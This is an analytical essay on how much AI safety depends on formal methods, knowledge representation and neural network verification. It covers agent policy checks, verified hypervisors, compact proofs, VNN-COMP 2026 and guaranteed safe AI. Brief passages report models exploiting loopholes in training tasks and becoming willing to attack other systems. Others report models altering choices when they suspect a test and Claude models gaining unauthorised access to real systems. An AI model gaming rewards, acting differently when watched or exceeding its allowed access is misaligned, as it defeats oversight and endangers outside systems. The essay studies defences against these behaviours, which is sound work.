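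Deep learning could also have created a shortage of formal-methods specialists by increasing the need for them, even if it drew none away. The number of specialists that was adequate for railways, chips and aircraft in 2012 may be too small if AI developers now also want proofs about their systems. Reducing deep learning's share of research money would not solve such a shortage unless some of the money went to training more people in formal methods.

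## Which alignment tools depend on these skills

The number of specialists AI safety needs depends on the tools safety researchers use. One can test the third premise for each tool by asking whether it would stop working, work less well or be unaffected if nobody had skills in formal methods, knowledge representation or verification.

The test applies to the people who build a tool as well as those who use it. A laboratory that rents a formally verified server depends on whoever verified it, even if none of its staff can read a proof. The test also makes a shortage look more harmful than an actual one would be, since some specialists would remain and a dozen people may be enough to maintain a tool for all its users.

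### Training, evaluation and monitoring

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one language model, describes methods that mostly need machine learning engineering and statistics. Other laboratories may work differently. After initial training on large amounts of data, Anthropic trains the model to act on the values in a "constitution", a document in ordinary language. It also pays people to choose between the model's answers and to try to provoke bad ones. In a common variant, another AI system makes the choices. None of these methods depends on people who can write formal specifications, because nobody has a formal definition of honesty or most other values a constitution might contain.

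Training does use exact specifications in one place, reinforcement learning, where a program often scores the model's attempts at tasks. If the score has a loophole, the model can learn to exploit it, just as the program that always returned an empty list satisfied a careless definition of sorting. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month that April and found problems, including loopholes, in more than 10% of the tasks. In an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 sets of tasks with known loopholes. In later simulations, that model was willing to attack other computer systems to get a high score.

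People trained in formal methods have practice at finding such loopholes. Anthropic relies instead on automated checks, human review and a rule that tasks must conform to an agreed specification.

Behavioural evaluations measure what a model does in many situations, which takes experimental design and statistics. In 43% of the audit transcripts for a later model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the model's behaviour changed as a result. Comparing similar situations with and without signs of a test takes the same experimental skills and would help to estimate the change. A proof that covered every input would avoid the problem, but nobody can yet prove much about networks of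 this size.

Monitoring also depends mainly on machine learning. Developers use trained models or simple rules to flag worrying actions by AI systems, then measure how many problems these monitors miss and how many false alarms they raise.

### Security of models and infrastructure

Formal verification has a clearer use in security, because attackers look for cases that nobody tested. The attacker may be a thief who wants a model's weights, or a model that tries to leave its isolated test environment. Anthropic's security work in 2026 included reducing the number of accounts that can access weights and blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, describes several layers of isolation around training and evaluation.

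Much of this isolation depends on hypervisors, programs that let several virtual machines share a computer while keeping them apart. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, describes a formally verified hypervisor component from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS proved that the verified operations meet their specification, are free of run-time errors and unsafe uses of memory, and give no unauthorised party a way to read or change a virtual machine's private data. The models and proofs total around 260,000 lines according to AWS's *Nitro Isolation Engine*, an announcement to researchers, and 330,000 according to slides from AWS (2026). Even the lower figure is well above the 165,000 lines of the main seL4 proofs.

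These guarantees assume that the compiler and the hardware are correct, and so far they cover only the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. The component runs on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processors, whereas laboratories train large models on specialised chips, so it would be more useful for isolating the programs that a model writes and runs.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported an incident that shows another limit. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests because an outside company's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. A verified hypervisor would not have helped, since the models did not have to break out of anything. A formal check of the network settings might have caught the mistake, but only if someone had specified that no route to the internet should exist.

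Without formal methods, security teams would still have testing, audits and several layers of defence, but they would lose the strongest assurance available for a few critical components.

### Compact proofs

Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a network produces its outputs, relies mostly on linear algebra and experiments, such as switching off part of a network and measuring what changes. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of explanation into a mathematical guarantee.

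The researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, from different random starting points, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one layer, an internal width of 32 and a single attention head, which gives every number in the list a weight and passes on a weighted average of information about the numbers. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of lists.

There are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million. Running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, or 140 trillion. The method soon becomes impractical for longer lists, because there are more than a quintillion possible lists of ten numbers.

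Gross and colleagues examined the weights and found that the network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one less than it. The network then copies whichever number gets the most attention. For the list 7, 20, 50, 13, nearly all the attention goes to 50, so the network outputs 50.

The researchers used their understanding of the networks to write shorter proofs. Each proof combines a computation on the weights with a theorem showing that the result can never exceed the network's true accuracy. For the list above, the proof only has to check simpler lists that also have 50 as the largest number and 13 in last place, but contain at most one other value, such as (7, 7, 50, 13) and (20, 50, 20, 13). Attention takes averages, so the joint effect of 7 and 20 lies between their separate effects. If the network outputs 50 for all the simpler lists, it must therefore also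 output 50 when 7 and 20 appear together. This proof needs only about 2²⁵ operations, or 34 million, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

An even shorter proof relies on the finding that small numbers receive little attention. It groups all sufficiently small numbers together and assumes the worst case for the whole group. This reduces the work to about 2²¹ (2 million) operations but lowers the guaranteed accuracy to 70.2%, though the networks' actual accuracy is unchanged.

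Skill at proof made a large difference here. Without one algebraic trick, the shortest of these proofs would have guaranteed only 34.9% for about the same amount of computation. The trick applies to sums whose parts depend on the same variable. Suppose one part is 0 in case A and 10 in case B, and the other is the reverse. The sum is always 10, but adding the parts' minimums gives a guarantee of 0. Moving the shared variation into one part before taking the minimums restores the guarantee of 10.

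Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Among the shorter proofs, those based on more faithful explanations tended to give higher guarantees, even at the same length. Researchers can therefore use the guarantee to grade an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge how accurate and simple an explanation is.

The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger networks is the build-up of small errors that follow no known pattern. An explanation never matches the weights exactly, and a proof has to allow for the remaining errors combining in the worst possible way. Suppose each layer can at most double the error it receives and adds 0.01 of its own. After ten layers the worst case is 10.23, more than a thousand times the error from one layer. The real errors may largely cancel, but a proof can't rely on this unless someone can show why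 they do. Even in the one-layer networks, simplifying three of the matrices separately made the error limit so large that the guarantee was worthless.

Later work extended compact proofs to networks that do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) and related operations. People still had to write a new proof for each network and task, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main bottleneck. The paper shows how one could instead generate a proof from a crosscoder, a tool trained to break a network's activity across many layers into separate features. In a test on a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, this method gave useful limits within single layers of one type, but the errors were too large to guarantee anything about the whole model.

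If nobody could write proofs, AI safety would lose compact proofs as a research method, but no widely used model currently relies on them for protection.

Formal verification can also check more common interpretability tools. Researchers often study a model through a simpler stand-in whose features correspond to recognisable topics. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) found that a small change of wording can alter which features are active. In the worst layer of one stand-in for GPT-2, an early language model, replacing one word with a synonym could leave only about 8 or 9 of the 20 most active features in place.

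Like other tests, this experiment cannot rule out worse cases. Ladner and Althoff therefore used verification software to prove a limit on how far the stand-in could differ from the model for every input in a set of similar inputs. Retraining one stand-in for this purpose reduced the proven limit by about 90%. The software cannot yet handle a full model, so they analysed each layer separately. Without such methods, most interpretability research would continue, but with weaker checks on its results.

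### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The technique comes from industries in which failures can kill people, and its uses now include cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. The people who write a safety case typically divide its main claim into smaller ones that evidence can support directly, and assess their confidence in the argument. They also keep it up to date throughout the system's life.

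Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar form. It bases its assessment of the risk from misaligned models on eight numbered claims. The third is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Four smaller claims support it, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models and tests of their alignment. Each of these four claims supports only a judgement of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

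Four moderately good reasons in a safety case can add up to a very good one, but only if they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. For example, if two independent tests each miss half of all dangerous models, only a quarter of those models will pass both. If both tests miss the same models, half will pass. Formal logic can help check whether a conclusion follows from the stated claims, and people trained in knowledge representation know how to make hidden assumptions explicit. But establishing whether two tests are independent also takes statistics and knowledge of the models. Safety cases would therefore work less well without formal skills, though they depend more on safety engineering.

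### Checking agents' actions against a policy

An agent is an AI system that can use tools, for example to send payments or change bookings. Software can check each action against a policy before the agent carries it out. This check is useful even if nobody understands the network, because it concerns only the action.

The policy has to be precise. In an example from *NOMOS* (2026), a company allows payments only to known counterparties. Someone must decide whether a counterparty becomes known through an earlier payment or only by being on an approved list. NOMOS turns written policies into rules and applies them to facts from tool results and the user's messages, never to the model's own claims. Defining such rules is knowledge representation on a small scale, much like the earlier example of prescribing software.

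Some policies concern the order of actions. Reading a confidential file and sending an email are both ordinary, but emailing a stranger right after reading the file may not be. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) introduces a formal language for such rules, with terms such as "Before" and "After". Its software checks whether the agent's next action would break a rule, given its earlier actions. *ActGov* (2026) reduces the agent's history to a limited set of records, so that software can check a policy without interpreting the whole conversation.

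Blocking an action can leave an agent stuck. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a plan, which software verifies before the agent uses any tool. If the software later blocks an unsafe action, the plan provides a way to continue. On average, agents with Soteria succeeded at tasks 1.7 times as often as agents with the best alternatives. They also never violated the specified policies, though this result covers only the rules that someone had written down.

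Much simpler checks can also work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) used short Python functions to block actions that would have corrupted a database, and agents completed more tasks as a result. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), most defences supplied with agents are simple rules. The paper also tests a logic that can express relations between data and the timing of actions. Policies written in this logic can distinguish harmful sequences of actions from harmless ones more precisely than simple rules can, but they may rely on text that an attacker can write. If formal methods skills were lost, developers could still write basic checks, but they could not produce verified plans or formal rules about sequences of actions.

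### How much each tool depends on formal skills

The last column shows what would happen if nobody had skills in formal methods, knowledge representation or verification.

| Tool | Main skills needed | Effect of losing formal skills |
|---|---|---|
| Training on written principles and feedback | Machine learning engineering, clear writing | Mostly unaffected |
| Behavioural evaluations | Statistics, experimental design | Unaffected |
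| Monitoring of agents | Machine learning engineering, statistics | Unaffected |
| Interpretability in general | Linear algebra, machine learning experiments | Works slightly less well |
| Compact proofs | Interpretability, mathematical proof | Stops working |
| Security of weights and infrastructure | Security engineering, verification of critical components | Works less well |
| Safety cases | Safety engineering, statistics, explicit argument | Works less well |
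| Simple rules for agents | Programming, precise policy writing | Mostly unaffected |
| Formally checked agent policies | Specification, logic, solvers | Stops working |

The third premise therefore holds for some of the protections around a model, but hardly at all for the methods that shape the model's behaviour. It would hold much more widely if developers adopted "guaranteed safe AI", a family of proposals that rely on formal specifications, world models and proofs.

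### Whether experts or workable methods are missing

A defender of the third premise can object that deep learning has already narrowed the field the table describes. Laboratories may have chosen tools that need machine learning and statistics because their staff had those skills. The reply is that formal methods do not yet work on anything as large as a modern language model, so laboratories would have made similar choices even with more experts in them.

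Two groups with the expertise, Gross and colleagues and Ladner and Althoff, still ran into problems of scale, which suggests that a lack of experts is not the only problem. Gross and colleagues also suspect that there is often no short explanation for why errors in a network cancel, in which case more skill at proof might not help. This evidence favours the reply, but only weakly, because it rests on two small projects. More researchers might find methods that scale, and part of the difficulty with compact proofs was a shortage of people to write each one by hand.

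The objection is more convincing for infrastructure, where formal methods already work at a useful scale. Anthropic's August 2026 account of its security improvements covers isolation, access controls and monitoring, but not formal verification. Its job advertisements list the skill as useful but optional. One for a firmware-security specialist includes formal verification among the extras that strong candidates may have. Another, for a Security Labs Engineer, asks for deep knowledge of at least one unusual field, such as formal methods, applied cryptography or hardware security. An employer might write such advertisements because experts are scarce, or because verification is not a priority.

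The cost of expert labour seems to have mattered. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), which Gross and Agrawal helped write, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. It explains that such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic took on verification at this scale once an AI system could do much of the work.

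Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it and whether they will hold it back. These priorities do not include formal verification, although a company with Anthropic's money could hire many verification specialists if it expected them to solve the problem. Low demand is only weak evidence that the skill is not useful, because managers without a background in formal methods may overlook places where it would help. Still, a laboratory that hired ten such specialists today would probably gain more by assigning them to its test environments and agent policies than to proofs about its largest models.

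## Proving properties of neural networks

A guarantee about a trained network itself, and not only about the software around it, requires neural network verification. Given a trained network, a set of inputs and a limit on the output, a program called a verifier must either prove that no input in the set produces an output that breaks the limit, or find one that does. The set is usually infinite, so nobody can run the network on every input. It might contain every picture that differs from a given photograph by a tiny amount in each pixel. Verifiers work automatically, unlike the hand-written compact proofs described earlier.

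Most of a network's arithmetic consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding the results, which is easy to reason about. The difficulty comes from the function a neuron then applies to the sum, whose graph is not a straight line. Verification research mostly deals with the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A ReLU is "active" when it passes its input through and "inactive" when it outputs zero. The formula for the network's output depends on which ReLUs are active.

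### Bounding a small network

Suppose a network takes two numbers, x and y, each between −1 and 1, and outputs ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y). If x is 0.5 and y is 0.2, the output is 0.7 + 0.3, or 1. The task is to find the largest possible output.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, tracks the smallest and largest possible values through each step. Both x + y and x − y lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2, and the total is at most 4. This limit is correct but loose, because interval arithmetic doesn't account for both ReLUs sharing the same y. The first outputs 2 only when y is 1 and the second only when y is −1, so they can't both output 2 at once.

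A linear relaxation preserves some of these connections. It replaces each ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. For an input z between −2 and 2, the best such line is z/2 + 1, which equals the ReLU at both ends of the range. The output is therefore at most (x + y)/2 + 1 + (x − y)/2 + 1. The y terms cancel, leaving x + 2, which is at most 3 because x is at most 1.

The remaining error comes from the straight lines. When x is 1 and y is 0, each ReLU outputs 1, but each line gives 1.5. Splitting every ReLU into its two cases removes the error, because the output is linear in each case.

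| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Output | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 2x | 2 |
| Active | Inactive | x + y | 2 |
| Inactive | Active | x − y | 2 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is 2. Interval arithmetic proves that the output is at most 4, but proving "at most 3" requires the relaxation, and proving "at most 2.5" requires the four cases. If the relaxation fails to prove "at most 2.5", the claim could still be true, so the verifier can only answer "unknown". If the claim is "at most 1.5", the verifier should return a counterexample, such as x = 1 and y = 0.

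The number of cases doubles with each ReLU. Ten ReLUs have 1,024 combinations, and 300 have about 2 × 10^90. Verifiers therefore use bounds that are quick to compute to prove as much as possible before splitting any ReLU into separate cases. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that bounding methods can make "stupid mistakes" because their bounds are so loose, but reports that they work well in practice.

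### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Before 2017, specialised verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden neurons. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified networks with 300 ReLUs. They tested their method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. An earlier design looked up its advice in a two-gigabyte table. The prototype replaced the table with 45 small networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to "strong right". Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out faults in situations between those tested.

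Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. It represents the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, whose values may be inconsistent at first. It then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough for the program to deduce the state of all the others. On eight simple problems with a four-hour limit, the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds.

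The researchers then checked ten properties that mattered for safety. They proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead in certain conditions. Proving one property for 41 networks took about 110 hours in total, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four. Reluplex also found an input for which one network's advice did not match the original table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining the network.

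Another property failed for 35 of the 36 networks tested. It required that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues judged the networks' behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. The specification was at fault, and it took people who understood the aircraft system to recognise that.

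### Bound propagation and branching

The leading verifiers now rely on bounds like the x + 2 in the example. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, which is named after three of the methods it combines.

CROWN carries linear bounds through the network one layer at a time. If a later layer subtracts a ReLU's output, the verifier also needs a line that is never above the ReLU. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 works. The alpha method uses gradients to adjust these slopes to get the tightest final bound, much as training adjusts a network's weights.

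When the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases and bounds each case separately, a procedure called branch and bound. The beta method uses the ReLU's known state in each case to compute the new bounds.

In the small example, suppose the verifier has to prove that the output is at most 2.5, and it splits the first ReLU into inactive and active cases. If that ReLU is inactive, the output is just ReLU(x − y), which is at most 2, so this case is proved. If it is active, the relaxation still gives a limit of 3, so the verifier must also split the second ReLU. The proof takes three cases instead of four. In a large network, one good bound can let the verifier skip millions of combinations.

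Graphics chips can calculate bounds for many cases at once, so this approach, unlike most logical reasoning, gains a lot of speed from them. Building such a tool requires knowing both how to program graphics chips and how to tell whether a bound is valid.

### How hard the problem is

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can break a limit is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Here a solution is an input that makes the network break the limit, and running the network on that input checks it. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

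Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. The network represents true as 1 and false as 0, so "not C" becomes 1 − C. If a, b and c are the values of a clause's three terms, the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The network then adds up the results for all clauses. With 20 clauses, the output can reach 20 only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that can determine whether the output ever reaches 20 can also solve the puzzle. Extra neurons rule out inputs between 0 and 1, such as 0.5.

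In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a machine-checked proof. This old conjecture held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). For a million variables, √log n is about 3.7, so the new exponent is a little over a quarter of the old one, ignoring constant factors. Solving 3-SAT at that size would still take impossibly long. The result leaves open whether NP problems have fast solutions, so the NP-completeness of network verification stands.

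Some more precise results are now less well supported than they were. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) examines whether verification becomes easy for networks with few inputs or layers. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions, each with its own linear formula, and a simple verifier can check every region. With d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons, the number of regions is at most proportional to n^d. Doubling the neurons therefore multiplies this limit by 4 if there are two inputs and by 1,024 if there are ten.

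Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Froese and colleagues concluded that no method could do much better than checking every region. Someone might now find a faster method, although the refutation of the hypothesis doesn't supply one. Their other results don't depend on the hypothesis. They include proofs that several verification problems are NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP), even for networks with only one or two inputs, if the number of layers can grow.

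Adding small random noise to a ReLU network's weights does not make exact verification easy. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) examined whether hard cases depend on unlucky combinations of weights that a little noise would disrupt. He built networks from 3-SAT puzzles in which either every clause can hold at once or at least a tenth must fail. The gap between the two outcomes grows with the number of clauses, so small random changes to the weights almost never alter the correct answer. His proof relies on the standard assumption that randomised algorithms cannot solve NP problems quickly, and does not need the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

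All these results concern the worst case. Soltanalian does not claim that ordinary trained networks are usually hard to verify, and Reluplex succeeded on most of the aircraft properties. Experiments are needed to show what verifiers can handle in practice.

### The 2026 competition

The yearly competition VNN-COMP is the main experiment of this kind. In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools, up from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 main track had 3,373 tasks, each with a network, a property and a time limit. Average time limits ranged from about 20 seconds to 20 minutes per task, depending on the benchmark. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The table shows the top four tools and a deliberately simple one, SuperSimple.

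| Tool | Team | Place | Tasks solved | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | 1 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | Stony Brook University | 2 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | CEA-List, a French public research institute | 3 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | George Mason University | 4 | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | RWTH Aachen University | 9 | 1,551 | 14 |

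The winner solved about 94% of the tasks. That figure depends on which tasks people chose to submit, and not all the tasks were demanding. SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample and tries to prove the property with bounds but never splits a ReLU, solved 46%.

The wrong answers show that verifiers, like other software, have bugs. One benchmark tests for them by turning 100 logic puzzles with known answers into networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. Rounding also causes errors, because many verifiers calculate with exact numbers while computers run networks with rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every verifier to produce a proof that another program can check.

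The networks ranged from about a hundred to 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that include a network's weights. The smallest were among those made from logic puzzles, and the largest was VGG-16, an image classifier. VGG-16's parameter count overstates what verifiers can do, because some of its tasks allow changes to only a single pixel, which can leave many ReLUs in a known state.

Some openly released language models have about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. Proving properties of them is probably harder by a much larger factor, because a language model accepts a far wider range of inputs than slight changes to a photograph's pixels, and it runs again for every word or part of a word it writes.

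### Attempts on transformers

Language models are also hard to verify because of their design. Most are transformers, which use a function called softmax to turn a list of scores into weights that add up to 1. If there are two scores, each between −1 and 1, either weight can be anything from 0.12 to 0.88. If the transformer uses these weights to average two values that are both 1, the result is always 1. But interval arithmetic treats the weights as unrelated, so it gives a range from 0.24 to 1.76. Such errors can build up from layer to layer.

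The competition included two vision transformers, which classify images and have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. A trillion-parameter language model is about 13 million times as large. The team behind alpha-beta-CROWN designed these transformers to be easier to verify, with only two or three layers and a simpler method of rescaling the numbers between layers. The transformers classify only about 60% of images correctly. The task is to prove that a transformer's classification of an image stays the same when every colour value changes by at most 1/255 of its range.

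Several projects from 2026 try to go further. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) proposes exact optimisation of the softmax function to get tighter bounds. Ladner and colleagues cite the NeuralSAT team's work towards verifying large GPT models. Ladner and Althoff had to treat each layer separately in their work on GPT-2, described earlier. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) uses formal language theory. A weighted automaton moves between states as it reads symbols and assigns a number to each move. These automata are much easier to analyse than transformers, but a proof about one applies to a transformer only if someone can also show that the two behave alike.

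*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that earlier work on certifying transformers focused on small changes chosen by an attacker. It aims instead to put an upper bound on the probability of rare unsafe outputs. This guarantee is weaker. If a developer proved that at most one answer in a million was unsafe, a service that gave a billion answers a day could still give 1,000 unsafe ones daily. But such a guarantee may be easier to achieve. The NNV team from Vanderbilt University added a probabilistic method to its verifier because the method copes better with large networks.

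### Who builds the verifiers

Universities and public research institutes built nearly all the tools in the 2026 competition. One entrant had no affiliation, and no leading AI laboratory took part. The eleven teams named 34 members in total. Many researchers in the field did not enter, but judging by this total, few people seem to maintain the best-known tools.

The teams' methods suggest that their members had several kinds of training, though the competition report does not give their education. NeuralSAT adapts the search techniques of logic solvers. PyRAT uses abstract interpretation, a formal method first used on ordinary software. CORA and NNV calculate which states a system can reach, as engineers do for control systems. Alpha-beta-CROWN uses machine-learning software throughout. The Reluplex team was similarly mixed, as some members had worked on logic solvers and others on aircraft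 collision avoidance.

Much of the verification community still comes from formal methods. Wooding's *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* invited researchers interested in formal methods and in tools that give guarantees about neural networks. The event took place alongside CAV, a verification conference. A decline in formal-methods training would therefore probably leave fewer people to build neural network verifiers, although some could still come from machine learning.

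Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, however, built the verifier Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it came within 3% of the winner's score. Their other entry, nnenum, which Bak first published years earlier, came eleventh. AI has clearly reduced the labour of building a verifier, but it is less clear how much expertise the work still needs, because Bak has long experience in the field and Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques. A team of newcomers using the same AI tools would be a better test of this.

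### Whether narrow guarantees are useful

The main objection to using neural network verification for alignment is that the properties it can prove are far from "does not deceive". Many image benchmarks concern local robustness, meaning that the network gives the same answer for every picture close to a given one. This is easy to state as inequalities, such as "the score for 'cat' is higher than the score for 'dog'". Whether a sentence is deceptive depends on the facts, what the speaker knows and what the listener is likely to conclude. Nobody knows how to express that as inequalities, and a faster verifier would not help.

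The safeNLP benchmark is the closest to the subject of honesty. Chatbots may have a legal duty to disclose that they are not human, so one of the benchmark's two small networks recognises questions such as "Are you a robot?" A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers collect many rewordings of a question, draw the smallest box that contains all their lists, and use a verifier to try to prove that the network recognises every point in the box. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers. Even with a perfect proof that the network recognises the question, the chatbot could still give a false answer.

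Narrow guarantees can also be hard to obtain. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen trained image classifiers to be easy to certify. One classified 84% of test images correctly, but the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN could prove for only 66% that the answer was correct and would stay the same if each colour value changed by up to 2/255 of its range. A network of the same design classified 57% correctly, and the verifier could certify 35% for changes of up to 8/255. Across six such networks, about 5% of the checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

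In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues that people need not deploy powerful neural networks directly. They could instead use AI to write ordinary programs, verify those programs and deploy only them, which would reduce the need for proofs about the network. This would still require formal methods, but it would remove much of the case for training specialists in neural network verification.

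Defenders of the field can reply that a narrow property is often what engineers need. A collision-avoidance network has only five inputs, so a proof can cover whole classes of encounters rather than only inputs close to a few test cases. Collins Aerospace contributed benchmark networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. Some of the properties to be proved require the estimate to stay within a given range for certain sensor readings. Collins hopes such proofs will help satisfy aviation authorities. Other competition benchmarks cover traffic-sign recognition and cruise control for cars, the limits on power lines in an electricity grid, and controllers that must keep a machine within safe conditions from any starting point in a given range.

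In most of these cases, physics or regulation already provides a precise requirement, and the networks are small enough to check. The reply is therefore a good reason to keep training verification specialists, and it supports the third premise for AI that controls physical equipment. It does little to support that premise for language models, because more specialists would help there only if they could also overcome the problems of scale and specification.

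Even for aircraft, a proof about the network is only part of the argument for safety. Katz and colleagues proved properties of the advice the networks give, and left it to future work to show that aircraft following the advice would avoid each other. Showing that also requires a mathematical model of how the aircraft move.

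## Specifications and world models for AI systems

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for proving that much more capable systems are safe, again using a model of their surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term. The paper's 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex.

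The proposals combine three parts. A world model predicts what will happen if the AI system produces a given output. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier shows that, according to the model, the system's outputs lead only to acceptable outcomes, or that the probability of any other outcome is below a stated limit. Without a world model, a specification can restrict only the system's outputs. For example, it could cap the dose that a medical system recommends, but it could not require the patient's blood pressure to stay above a safe minimum.

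A verifier can check each output before it takes effect, so nobody has to understand the network that produced it. This avoids the scale problem that limits neural network verification, but it moves the difficulty to the world model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues think this may often be worthwhile. The rules of chess are much simpler than a description of how to play well, and a model of an AI system's surroundings may likewise be simpler than an explanation of its decisions.

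Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already made a stronger proposal in *Provably safe systems*. They would require even an inscrutable AI system to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends, and they believe people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough for this. Each sensor, memory chip and processor would have a physics-based proof that it meets its specification, and proofs about larger systems would build on these.

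Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The 2024 paper, which they helped write, more modestly presents guaranteed safe AI as one part of a portfolio that also includes testing and interpretability. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark has since proposed a legal ban on artificial general intelligence that has no quantitative safety bounds, much as the law bans selling drugs without them.

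### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table groups some of the levels and adds the main skills each seems to need.

| Part | Level | What the developer has | Main skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0–1 | No explicit model, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Machine learning |
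| World model | 2 | A learned system that proposes models of cause and effect, tested against models from scientists | Machine learning, statistics |
| World model | 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Knowledge representation, expertise in the domain |
| World model | 4 | Models proved to be valid simplifications of physical laws | Formal methods, physics |
| World model | 5 | No model, because the specification covers every possible world | Formal methods |
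| Specification | 0–1 | None, or the intuitions of human judges | No formal skills |
| Specification | 2 | Ordinary language that an AI system interprets | Clear writing, machine learning |
| Specification | 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few manageable properties | Specification |
| Specification | 4 | Logic in which neural networks define some of the terms | Specification, machine learning |
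| Specification | 5 | Parts that AI writes and people audit | Reading specifications critically |
| Specification | 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety properties | Specification, knowledge representation |
| Specification | 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | Nobody knows how to write this |
| Verifier | 0–3 | No guarantee, or tests of increasing quality | Testing, statistics |
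| Verifier | 4–5 | Fuzzing, without or with access to the system's internal states | Software testing, security |
| Verifier | 6–7 | A search that would cover every case if it ran for ever | Probability, machine learning |
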